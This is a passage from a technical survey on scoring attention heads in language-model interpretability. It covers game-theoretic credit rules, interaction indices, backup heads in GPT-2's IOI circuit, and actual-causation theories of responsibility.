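Other axioms single out the prenucleolus. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) lists four: the rule gives exactly one split, ignores the players' names, adjusts the scores correspondingly when payoffs are rescaled or a fixed amount is added for a player, and satisfies the reduced game property. In a reduced game, some players' scores are fixed and the others divide what remains. Each coalition of the others may enlist any of the fixed players by giving them their scores, and the property requires that the rule give the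 others the same scores as before. This makes sense for a firm that hires workers at a going wage, but it is hard to find an ablation experiment that corresponds to it.

### Self-duality as a criterion

A rule is self-dual if it gives the same scores for surviving performance and for damage. In *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, Abe (2026) explains that a voter's power should be the same whether one looks at the coalitions that can pass a proposal or at those that can block it.

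| Rule | Two-head, surviving | Two-head, damage | Three-head, surviving | Three-head, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Shapley | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Banzhaf | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Core | Empty | Every non-negative split of 1 | Only (1, 0, 0) | Empty |
| Prenucleolus | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |

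The Banzhaf value is self-dual. A head's marginal contribution to a coalition S in the dual game equals its marginal contribution, in the original game, to the other heads outside S. Since the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, the average is the same in both games. Weighted Banzhaf values are self-dual only at an ablation rate of 50%. For example, a head's score at a rate of 5% in the original game is its score at 95% in the dual.

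Abe also shows that self-duality doesn't follow from the more familiar axioms. One of his examples is the three-head game. A rule could give U, P and B 1/3 each in this game and use the Shapley value in every other game with payoffs of 0 or 1. It would be efficient, treat interchangeable players equally, give null players nothing, and satisfy a restricted form of additivity. It would fail only self-duality, because it would still give (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) in the damage version.

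One argument for requiring self-duality is that a game and its dual contain the same measurements. If a paper reports only that a head is "important", the ranking shouldn't depend on whether the researcher subtracted the payoffs from the intact model's score. However, keeping a behaviour and disabling it are different aims. In the three-head game, (1, 0, 0) identifies the one head that must be kept, while (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) gives credit to both ways of disabling the behaviour. A general importance score therefore needs to be self-dual, but a score meant for only one of these aims doesn't.

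The modified nucleolus is a self-dual variant of the prenucleolus that minimizes the differences between excesses instead of the excesses themselves. It gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in both versions of the three-head game.

### Uses in machine learning

Few researchers have applied these ideas to the parts of a network. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues, in their 2023 work on pruning, scored neurons with Shapley and Banzhaf values and named the core and the nucleolus as untried alternatives. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) groups the neurons of a transformer's MLPs using a related idea of stability. A grouping is stable if no set of neurons would all score higher, by a chosen measure of preference, in a group of their own. The method finds groups but doesn't divide credit among their members.

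Most other work scores input features or training examples, and much of it concerns how much computation is needed. The least core has one constraint for every coalition, but Yan and Procaccia show that a modest random sample of coalitions is enough to find a split that satisfies most of the constraints. They also prove that even approximating the nucleolus can require a number of coalitions that grows as 2<sup>n/3</sup>, which is about 280 trillion for 144 heads.

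Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, found that sampling makes harmful players harder to identify, even when useful players remain easy to find. The choice of split within the least core also affects the scores. In one of their examples, four useful players earn a large bonus together, and either of two "distractors" destroys it, although each distractor adds a little to most coalitions. The Shapley value gives each distractor 3, and the prenucleolus gives each −10. An ordinary solver returned another least-core split, which gave the two identical distractors 5 and −25.

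This sensitivity to harm could mislead a researcher studying backups. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines a contextual distractor as a feature that lowers the score when added to all the others. In its main example, an image classifier associates a red marker with dogs, and the marker lowers the "cat" score of a complete cat picture. If the definition is applied to heads, name-mover 9.6 counts as a distractor because noising it raises the logit difference, even though this head writes the right answer.

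Delbianco and Tohmé come closest to testing redundant parts. They scored the 15 inputs of a model that forecasts retail orders, three of which were price, cost and margin. Any two of these determine the third, so the model can get the same information in several ways. The core was empty, and every split of the total payoff left some set of inputs short by at least 61% of that total. The prenucleolus gave margin −0.20, while its Shapley value was −0.01. The model couldn't predict new orders, so the scores describe only how it produces its forecasts. A surrogate with pairwise interactions explained about 90% of the variance in the payoffs of unseen coalitions but got some prenucleolus scores wrong by about 0.18.

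None of these studies tests the core or the nucleolus on backup heads, though doing so would take little computation for a small group. Delbianco and Tohmé put the limit for exact calculation at roughly 20 players. The IOI circuit has 11 name-movers and backups in total, which make 2,048 coalitions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* already measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the same circuit.

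## Scoring interactions between heads

Scores for individual heads can't show whether two heads can stand in for each other or depend on each other. The Shapley value gives P and B 1/2 each whether either head is enough or both are necessary. An interaction score is given to a pair or larger set of heads as a whole. For P and B, it is −1 when either is enough and 1 when both are necessary.

### Harsanyi dividends

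The simplest interaction score for a set T is its Harsanyi dividend d<sub>T</sub>, which is T's payoff minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. In the two-head game, P and B each have a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1. In the three-head game, {U, P} and {U, B} each have 1, the full set has −1, and every other set has 0.

In the three-head game, P and B can replace each other, but neither does anything without U. The dividend of P and B is therefore zero, and their redundancy appears only in the dividend of all three heads. A search through pair dividends would miss this redundancy. The same could happen in the IOI circuit, where the name-movers and their backups rely on the S-inhibition heads.

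The Shapley value divides each set's dividend equally among its heads because it averages over random orders of restoring the heads one at a time. In each order, the dividend is added to the payoff when the set's last head is restored, and each head in the set is equally likely to be last.

The sign of a larger set's dividend is hard to interpret. If any one of several copies is enough, each copy has a dividend of 1, each pair −1, each set of three 1, and so on. Three purely redundant heads therefore have a positive joint dividend.

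### The Shapley and Shapley–Taylor indices

Most pair scores avoid this difficulty by averaging one quantity over many coalitions:

δ<sub>ij</sub>(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

δ is the change in head i's marginal contribution when head j joins the coalition. The term INT, the gap between noising and denoising, is the same quantity calculated between one head and the rest of the model. In the three-head game, δ for P and B is 0 without U and −1 with U. For U and P, it is 1 without B and 0 with B.

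The Shapley interaction index treats the pair {P, B} as a single player, orders it randomly with the other heads, and takes S to be the heads before it. U comes before the pair in half of these orders, which gives −1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index randomly orders all the heads individually and takes S to be the heads before both P and B. U comes before both in a third of these orders, which gives −1/3.

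| Three-head game | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

Both indices are linear in the payoff, treat interchangeable heads alike, and give zero to any pair containing a head whose marginal contribution never changes. They differ in the axioms that relate the scores of sets with different numbers of heads.

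Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave axioms for the Shapley interaction index in 1999, as *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) recounts. Their recursive axiom requires the score of i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always working, minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent. If B is always working, P adds nothing and gets 0. If B is always absent, U and P are both necessary and P gets 1/2. The score of P and B is therefore −1/2. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the same axioms give the Banzhaf interaction index if single heads get their Banzhaf values instead of their Shapley values.

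Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency, so that the scores of single heads and pairs add up to the whole payoff. They also added an interaction distribution axiom. Suppose the payoff is 1 only if every head in a set T of two or more is working. If the researcher scores nothing larger than pairs, this axiom gives single heads no credit, and efficiency and symmetry then make the pairs inside T share the 1 equally. Every game is a sum of such games, so linearity fixes all the other scores. In terms of dividends,

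Shapley interaction = Σ<sub>T⊇{i,j}</sub> d<sub>T</sub>/(|T| − 1),

Shapley–Taylor = Σ<sub>T⊇{i,j}</sub> 2d<sub>T</sub>/(|T|(|T| − 1)).

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. If n heads are all necessary, the pair scores add up to n/2, although the payoff is only 1. Subtracting half of each pair score from each member's Shapley value restores the total but distorts the scores of single heads. In the three-head game, every head is left with 1/6, although no head achieves anything alone. *Faith-Shap* proposes choosing the efficient scores that fit the payoffs most closely, which gives the same result here.

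Their other example is a majority game, in which any two of three heads are enough. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Zero is a fair average of two opposite cases, because both heads in a pair are necessary when the third is absent (δ = 1) and redundant with each other when it is present (δ = −1). But a researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the heads work independently.

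The Shapley–Taylor index has a weakness for ablation studies because it relies more on heavily damaged models than the Shapley interaction index does. When it measures a pair, a third of the other heads are working on average, compared with half for the Shapley interaction index, and its single-head scores are add-one-in effects. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that drawing the orderings of heads from another distribution preserves efficiency. A researcher could therefore give more weight to less damaged models, but only in the pair scores.

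The two indices also change differently if the researcher measures damage instead of surviving performance. Every Shapley interaction score keeps its size but changes sign, so the score for P and B in the three-head game goes from −1/2 to 1/2. Their Shapley–Taylor score also changes in size, from −1/3 to 2/3. A reader who doesn't know which payoff was used can therefore mistake heads that depend on each other for redundant ones.

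Extra backups move both scores closer to zero. If any one of n heads is enough, each pair scores −1/(n − 1) on the Shapley interaction index and −2/n on the Shapley–Taylor index. With 11 such heads, about the number of name-movers and backups in the IOI circuit, the scores would be −0.10 and −0.18, compared with −1 on both indices for two heads.

### Redundancy or interference

A negative score may also mean that one head interferes with another. Suppose head P writes the answer and head N erases it, but N does nothing if P is absent. Negative name-movers behave somewhat like this.

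| Heads working | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and its backup B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| P and the eraser N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The score is −1 in both cases, but removing B from the full set does nothing and removing N restores the answer. A positive score can also mislead. If either of two heads is enough to lower the payoff by 1, the payoffs for neither head, each head alone and both together are 0, −1, −1 and −1, so δ is 1 even though the heads are substitutes. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, single features had negative effects, and features that could substitute for each other had positive interactions.

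Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, proposed a separate score for redundancy. They studied models that classify combinations of text and images, and wanted to find words and image patches that can stand in for each other. For each coalition, they measure the gain from adding each feature alone and from adding both. Let g<sub>max</sub> be the larger single gain and g<sub>uv</sub> the joint gain. The score is

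mean of max(0, min(g<sub>uv</sub>, g<sub>max</sub>)) / (1 + mean of |g<sub>uv</sub> − g<sub>max</sub>|).

This redundancy score is 1 for P and B in the two-head game and 0 for P and N. But it is also 1 for P and an irrelevant head, because it uses only the larger single gain. An irrelevant head has an interaction index of zero with P, so requiring a negative index as well as a high redundancy score would exclude that pair.

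### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number per pair can't describe these relationships. Their theorem concerns three random bits and a model that outputs their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A missing bit takes a random value, so the expected output is 1/2 unless all three bits are present, when it is 0 or 1. The dividends of single bits and pairs are therefore zero, and the dividend of the three bits together is 1/2 or −1/2.

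According to the theorem, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair zero. The pairs get zero only if the researcher computes the Shapley–Taylor index up to sets of three. The set of three then gets the full 1/2 or −1/2, so the index still captures the interaction. If the researcher stops at pairs, each pair gets 1/6 or −1/6. The theorem shows that a table of pair scores can be inadequate, which is weaker than what the paper's title suggests.

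The paper's results on trained networks also need careful interpretation. The new method reportedly recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the pair indices, but a true synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4 should give a ratio of about 2. Positive and negative pair scores probably cancelled when the researchers averaged over inputs, which would inflate the ratio.

Their alternative gives each head three numbers, which they calculate from its marginal contributions:

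- **Unique:** the smallest marginal contribution to any coalition.
- **Redundant:** the contribution to the empty coalition minus the smallest.
- **Synergistic:** the largest contribution minus the contribution to the empty coalition.

The three values add up to the head's largest contribution, not to its share of the payoff, so the method isn't efficient. It isn't additive either, because different coalitions can produce the smallest contribution on different prompts.

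| Head | Smallest | Empty coalition | Largest | Unique, redundant, synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or B, two-head game | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| U, P or B, three-head game | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Eraser N, with P | −1 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 1, 0) |

The split identifies redundancy in the two-head game. In the three-head game, it gives U, P and B the same result, and none of them looks redundant, because P and B contribute nothing without U. It also classifies the eraser as redundant.

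Aghilar and colleagues score each pair's synergy and redundancy separately. Synergy is the largest positive value of δ, and redundancy is the magnitude of the most negative value. These scores work in the three-head game, where U and P have a synergy of 1 and P and B have a redundancy of 1, but they can't distinguish a backup from an eraser.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten IOI heads, using all 1,024 coalitions and averaging over five sets of 30 prompts. The payoff was the logit difference.

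| Head | Role | Empty coalition | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

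The empty-coalition column contains add-one-in effects, which Aghilar and colleagues wrongly equate with the scores from mean-ablating a single head. They mean-ablate every head outside a coalition, so in the empty coalition all ten heads are ablated and the other 134 are running. Each value in the column is therefore the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, whereas ablating one head of the intact model measures a leave-one-out effect. The perfect rank correlation they report compares the add-one-in effects with themselves. The values near zero for heads 9.9 and 4.11 mean that these heads do little when the other nine are ablated, so they don't show that ordinary ablation misses these heads.

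Head 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.153 on its own and by 0.191 at best, but lowers it by 1.214 in its worst coalition. Aghilar and colleagues label it a name-mover but explain the negative value as backup behaviour. Replaceability can reduce a head's contribution to zero but not below it, so simple substitution accounts for at most 0.153 of the head's redundancy of 1.368, and the rest is harm. Some of that harm might come from heads outside the game, since restoring 9.6 can weaken the backup heads and make the negative heads suppress "Mary" more strongly.

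The pair scores fit the known circuit better, but not in the way the paper describes. The table gives average synergy and redundancy for the ten heads and for a later run with 26 heads.

| Pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
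| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

In the ten-head run, both groups of heads that share a role have more synergy than redundancy, although the paper's caption describes such heads as mainly redundant. The clearest redundancy is between the duplicate-token and induction heads, which are the circuit's two routes for detecting the repeated name. The strongest synergy is between the induction and S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence. Both results are expected from the circuit's structure. With 26 heads, heads that share a role have about as much synergy as redundancy.

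The larger run also includes backup heads, but the redundancy scores do not single them out. The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 have by far the highest redundancy, at 3.07 and 2.70, while the six heads labelled as backups score between 0.02 and 0.19. All six backups have a negative add-one-in effect, probably because the heads they depend on are absent from the empty coalition, as U is in the three-head game. The run also leaves out three backups that Wang and colleagues identified, including 10.2, the best documented dormant one, and labels two other heads as backups instead.

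Interference also appears within pairs of heads. Negative heads paired with S-inhibition heads have an average synergy minus redundancy of −0.877, which Aghilar and colleagues read as redundancy. But S-inhibition heads steer the model towards "Mary" and negative heads lower the logit of "Mary", so they can't substitute for each other, and interference is the more natural reading.

### Interactions relative to ordinary inputs

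Dividends compare a head's output with its ablated value. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, compare it with what usually happens across inputs. They did most of this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Let x and y be the outputs of two heads, x<sub>0</sub> and y<sub>0</sub> their values on one prompt, and f the model's score. Their generalized Wick product is the part of f(x<sub>0</sub>, y<sub>0</sub>) that remains after subtracting three things: the average score, the average effect of setting x to x<sub>0</sub>, and the average effect of setting y to y<sub>0</sub>. If f = xy, it equals

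(x<sub>0</sub> − E[x])(y<sub>0</sub> − E[y]) − Cov(x, y).

The last term removes the interaction that the two heads have on average. MacLeod and colleagues measure that average interaction separately, with a generalized cumulant:

K = E[f when x and y come from the same input] − E[f when they come from independent inputs].

For f = xy, where x and y are the two heads' outputs, K is the covariance of x and y. Suppose an ablation replaces each head's output with its value on a separately chosen input. Then the pair's average dividend over prompts equals K, and the Wick product on any one prompt is that prompt's dividend minus K.

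This matters for permanent backups. Suppose two heads always agree, both writing 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the score is 1 if either writes 1. The average score is 1/2 when their outputs come from the same prompt and 3/4 when they come from independent prompts, so K is −1/4. The dividend is also −1/4 on every prompt, so the Wick product is always zero. The cumulant detects the redundancy, and the zero Wick product means that no prompt is unusual. MacLeod and colleagues mainly want to identify unusual prompts, because a new interaction on some input might mean that a deployed model is behaving in an unfamiliar way.

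One check for interactions that takes little compute is to ablate a group of heads together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. A difference proves that the heads interact, but they can also interact without producing a difference, because interactions can cancel. In the three-head game, every pair of heads interacts, yet removing all three does damage of 1, the same as the sum of the single removals.

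### Entropy as a payoff

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends without removing any heads. Bouchaffra recorded where each head attended most strongly on each of 500 school mathematics problems. The payoff of a coalition is the joint entropy H of its heads' records, which measures how much they vary from problem to problem.

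With entropy as the payoff, the dividend formula gives H<sub>ij</sub> − H<sub>i</sub> − H<sub>j</sub> for a pair of heads, which is never positive. Bouchaffra instead reports H<sub>i</sub> + H<sub>j</sub> − H<sub>ij</sub>, the mutual information between the two heads, which measures how much one head's record reveals about the other's. The paper's appendix switches to minus the entropy as the payoff. This matches the reported signs, which are positive for every pair and negative for every set of three. Bouchaffra takes the negative values as evidence of redundancy among three heads.

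The sizes of the dividends suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they are limited by the number of examples. Almost every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, has a dividend of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy that 500 examples allow. A head reaches this limit if its record is different for every example, and any two such heads have a mutual information of 6.215, whatever they do. For GPT-2, one set of three heads has a dividend of about −5.403. If two of those heads were at the limit, the dividend would be minus the entropy of the third, and the set does include a head with unusually low entropy. Testing for redundancy would require a larger sample or a coarser record.

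Even with enough data, entropy is a poor payoff for questions about behaviour because calculating it doesn't involve the model's answer. Name-movers and negative name-movers attend to the same word, so they would share a lot of information, yet they have opposite effects on the answer. A dormant backup may attend elsewhere in the intact model and start copying the name only after an ablation, and records from the intact model can't reveal that change.

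Entropy might still help researchers choose which heads to test. When Bouchaffra removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when random heads were removed. Random removal sometimes did better when the share removed was 12% or less. The scores aren't approximate Shapley values of either entropy or minus entropy, because they add each head's entropy to half its mutual information with the others, while the two terms have opposite signs in the dividend formula.

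Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a clearer link to behaviour. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step of generation and measured how pairs of heads carry information from one step to the next. The joint score measures information available only from both heads together, and the shared score measures information that each head has separately. In Gemma 3 12B, removing heads with relatively high joint scores reduced accuracy the most, removing random heads had a moderate effect, and removing heads with relatively high shared scores had the least effect. Only the ablation experiment showed that the last group can't consist mainly of essential heads that back each other up, because removing them together would then do great damage.

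### The cost of higher orders

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three and about 17 million sets of four. At the speed of the ten-head experiment, measuring every dividend up to pairs would take about 43 minutes for one set of prompts. Including sets of three would take 34 hours, and including sets of four would take about 50 days. Noise also grows with the number of heads, because the dividend of t heads combines 2<sup>t</sup> payoffs. If the payoffs' errors are independent, the dividend of a pair has 2 times the error of one payoff, and the dividend of ten heads has 32 times. Measuring all the coalitions on the same prompts reduces this noise.

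Averaged indices need many more coalitions. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, earlier methods for scoring interactions handle only about 20 features, whereas theirs handles about 1,000. It assumes that most interactions are negligible and uses a Fourier transform to find the others. For a payoff function v of n heads, the Fourier coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = 2<sup>−n</sup> Σ<sub>S</sub> (−1)<sup>|S∩T|</sup> v(S).

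In the two-head game, P, B and the pair each have a coefficient of −1/4. Multiplying a head's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value of 1/2, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives its interaction score of −1. Similar conversions give the Shapley and Shapley–Taylor indices, so a researcher can compare all these measures without running the model again.

One hundred features form about 79 million sets of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs. ProxySPEX, a later method by Butler and colleagues, reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the results of random ablations and computes Fourier coefficients from the trees. This works well when important interactions among many features contain important smaller ones, which was usually true of the language and image inputs they tested. It works less well when the smaller interactions are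 unimportant, as in XOR.

Butler and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B with American history questions. They took 96 heads at a time, from three neighbouring layers, and measured accuracy for 5,000 random coalitions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, explained more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three.

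Heads in the same layer run in parallel and never receive each other's output, so one can't take over in response to another. These interactions must therefore arise in later components, in the accuracy metric, or in the experiment itself. Butler and colleagues removed heads by zeroing their output, then scaled up the remaining heads in that layer, doubling their output if half were left. Removing one head therefore changed the output of every remaining head in its layer, which would create interactions even between otherwise independent heads.

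Sparse methods have more trouble with large groups of backups. If any one of 11 heads is enough, all the Fourier coefficients except the constant equal −1/2,048, so no small set of them describes the game. Random samples also contain little evidence of the redundancy. With each head ablated half the time, only two or three of 5,000 coalitions would be missing all 11, compared with about 211 at an ablation rate of 75%. If a researcher already suspects these 11 heads, measuring all 2,048 coalitions takes fewer runs than either sample and gives every dividend exactly.

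## Telling an active head from a dormant backup

A negative interaction score can show that P and B can replace each other, but it is a single number for the pair, so it doesn't show which head writes the answer in the intact model. Three different networks could produce the two-head game.

| Network | When both heads are working |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | Both heads write the answer |
| P is primary | P writes the answer and B stays silent |
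| B is primary | B writes the answer and P stays silent |

If later heads recompute their outputs, all three networks have the same payoffs, so a rule that uses only the payoffs must give the same scores in all three. Efficiency and symmetry make those scores 1/2 each, which misdescribes two of the networks.

Dropping symmetry alone doesn't solve this. A rule that always gave P the full credit would be right about one network and wrong about another. To do better, a rule needs information beyond the payoff function, such as what each head writes in the intact model or which head responds to which.

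In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue against symmetry for input features. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that contain the same information. They argue that if one feature causes the other, a user may reasonably want to give the cause all the credit. The corresponding argument for heads is that an explanation of an answer should name the head that produced it. In the intact GPT-2 small, backup head 10.6 directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, compared with 0.21 after Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers. Giving the backup as much credit as an active head would poorly describe how the intact model gets to "Mary".

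### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If the rocks hit together, the result is overdetermined, because it has two sufficient causes. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. In both cases, the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails a simple counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

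Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that ablation experiments rely on the same test. Duplicate heads are a case of overdetermination, and backup heads and the Hydra effect are cases of preemption. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption but not overdetermination in large language models. The effects of components with the same job usually add up, so removing one still does measurable damage. The IOI circuit's two routes for detecting the repeated name may come close to overdetermination, since both run in the intact model and Aghilar and colleagues found mainly redundancy between them.

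Mueller also claims that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, removing the primary head doesn't change the output, just as removing Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle. Wang and colleagues found the name-movers by patching their direct route to the output, so the backups could not respond.

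To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and both ablating components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive. Preemption should be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for others that start to matter. With overdetermination, the researcher may have no known component to start from.

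### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause keeps the counterfactual test but allows the researcher to hold other parts of the system fixed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set it out for systems of variables linked by equations. An event X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both X and the outcome happened.
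2. Under some setting of other variables, called a contingency, the outcome disappears without X. With X it remains, even if any of the variables outside the contingency go back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

They then define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that must change before the outcome depends on X. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

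To apply this to duplicate heads, let P and B equal 1 if the head is working. The equation is

answer = P or B.

The answer depends on P only after one change, the removal of B, so P's responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for B.

For a primary head and its backup, the model needs two more variables, p and b, which equal 1 if the head writes the answer:

p = P,

b = B and not p,

answer = p or b.

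In the intact model, p is 1 and b is 0. If the researcher holds b at 0, the answer depends on P. This requires no change to b's actual value, so P's responsibility is 1. B fails the second condition. Removing B matters only if P has already been removed, and then returning b to its actual value of 0 loses the answer even with B working. B is therefore not a cause, and its responsibility is 0.

Holding b at 0 while removing P is the same experiment as freezing the backup. The theory of actual causation therefore gives a reason to freeze later heads when we want to know which head produced the answer.

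One can object that the frozen state contradicts how the system works. In the rock example, Suzy doesn't throw in that state, yet Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses. Chockler and Halpern discuss excluding such settings, which reduces Suzy's responsibility to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for how normal a situation is. Neither change makes B a cause here, but P's score depends on whether the researcher accepts a state that the model's own computation would never produce.

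Responsibility behaves differently from the Shapley value in the toy games.

| Game | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-head (P, B), duplicates | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Two-head (P, B), B is a backup | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Both heads necessary (P, B) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Three-head (U, P, B), duplicates | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Three-head (U, P, B), B is a backup | (1, 1, 0) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

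Responsibility doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom, because its scores can add up to more than the payoff. But unlike individual Shapley values, it distinguishes a pair of heads that are both necessary from a pair that can replace each other.

Some definitions of a cause include the backup. Under the NESS test from legal theory, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. When the test is applied to coalitions in the two-head game, both heads are causes because each is sufficient alone. More generally, if payoffs are 0 or 1 and adding heads never lowers them, every head that isn't a null player is a cause under this test.

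Halpern later proposed a simpler definition, in which the researcher may hold other variables only at their actual values. P is still the only cause when B is a backup, but P and B together count as one cause when the heads are duplicates. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, criticises this definition with a poisoning case. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. Under the definition, Jane is part of the cause of his death if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given none. Dyrkolbotn finds it odd that Jane's status as a cause should depend on options Julie didn't take.

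In an ablation experiment, the replacement value corresponds to Julie's alternative. Suppose one head writes 0.5, another writes 1, and the model succeeds if the total is at least 1. If ablation sets both heads to zero, the weaker head is a null player. If ablation instead sets the stronger head to 0.5 and the weaker head still to zero, the model succeeds with either head intact and fails with both ablated, which is the two-head game. A researcher could therefore turn an irrelevant head into a backup by changing how they ablate a different head.

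### When equal credit is right

Actual causation concerns what happened on a particular prompt. Many researchers instead want to know what the network can do, and the difference between P and B may not matter for that question. For example, the scores (1, 0) would mislead someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because B is also a target but scores 0.

Chockler and Halpern use responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If each of three duplicate parts has a responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the loss of any two. An engineer checking a system's robustness wants a spare part to count even if it has never been used. Likewise, a safety researcher checking whether a model could still carry out a dangerous behaviour after an edit wants dormant backups to count.

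Equal credit is also reasonable for someone who has only the payoffs. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. They use it to judge actions, but the same average works for heads. If a researcher thinks P and B are equally likely to be the primary head, each has an expected responsibility of 1/2, however likely it is that they are duplicates. If better evidence ruled out B as the primary head, and the researcher thought the other two networks equally likely, P would get 3/4 and B 1/4.

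### Rules that use an order or a graph

Several rules from game theory let a researcher add information about the heads. The weighted Shapley value gives each head a fixed weight and divides every Harsanyi dividend in proportion to the weights, instead of equally. It is easy to misuse with redundant heads, because a larger weight can lower a head's score by giving it more of a negative dividend. If P has three times B's weight in the two-head game, P receives three quarters of the pair's dividend of −1 and scores 1/4, while B scores 3/4.

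Frye and colleagues compute asymmetric Shapley values by assigning possibly unequal probabilities to the orders in which heads join, then averaging each head's marginal contributions with those probabilities. The scores remain efficient and additive, and null players still get zero. Frye and colleagues describe these as the only rules with these properties, but that requires a further condition to rule out negative weights on some orders.

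They suggest two ways to use causal knowledge. A distal ordering puts causes before their effects and so gives more credit to root causes, while a proximate ordering puts effects first and gives more credit to immediate causes. In one experiment, they explained a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about three percentage points of accuracy, because it helps predict several of the later features.

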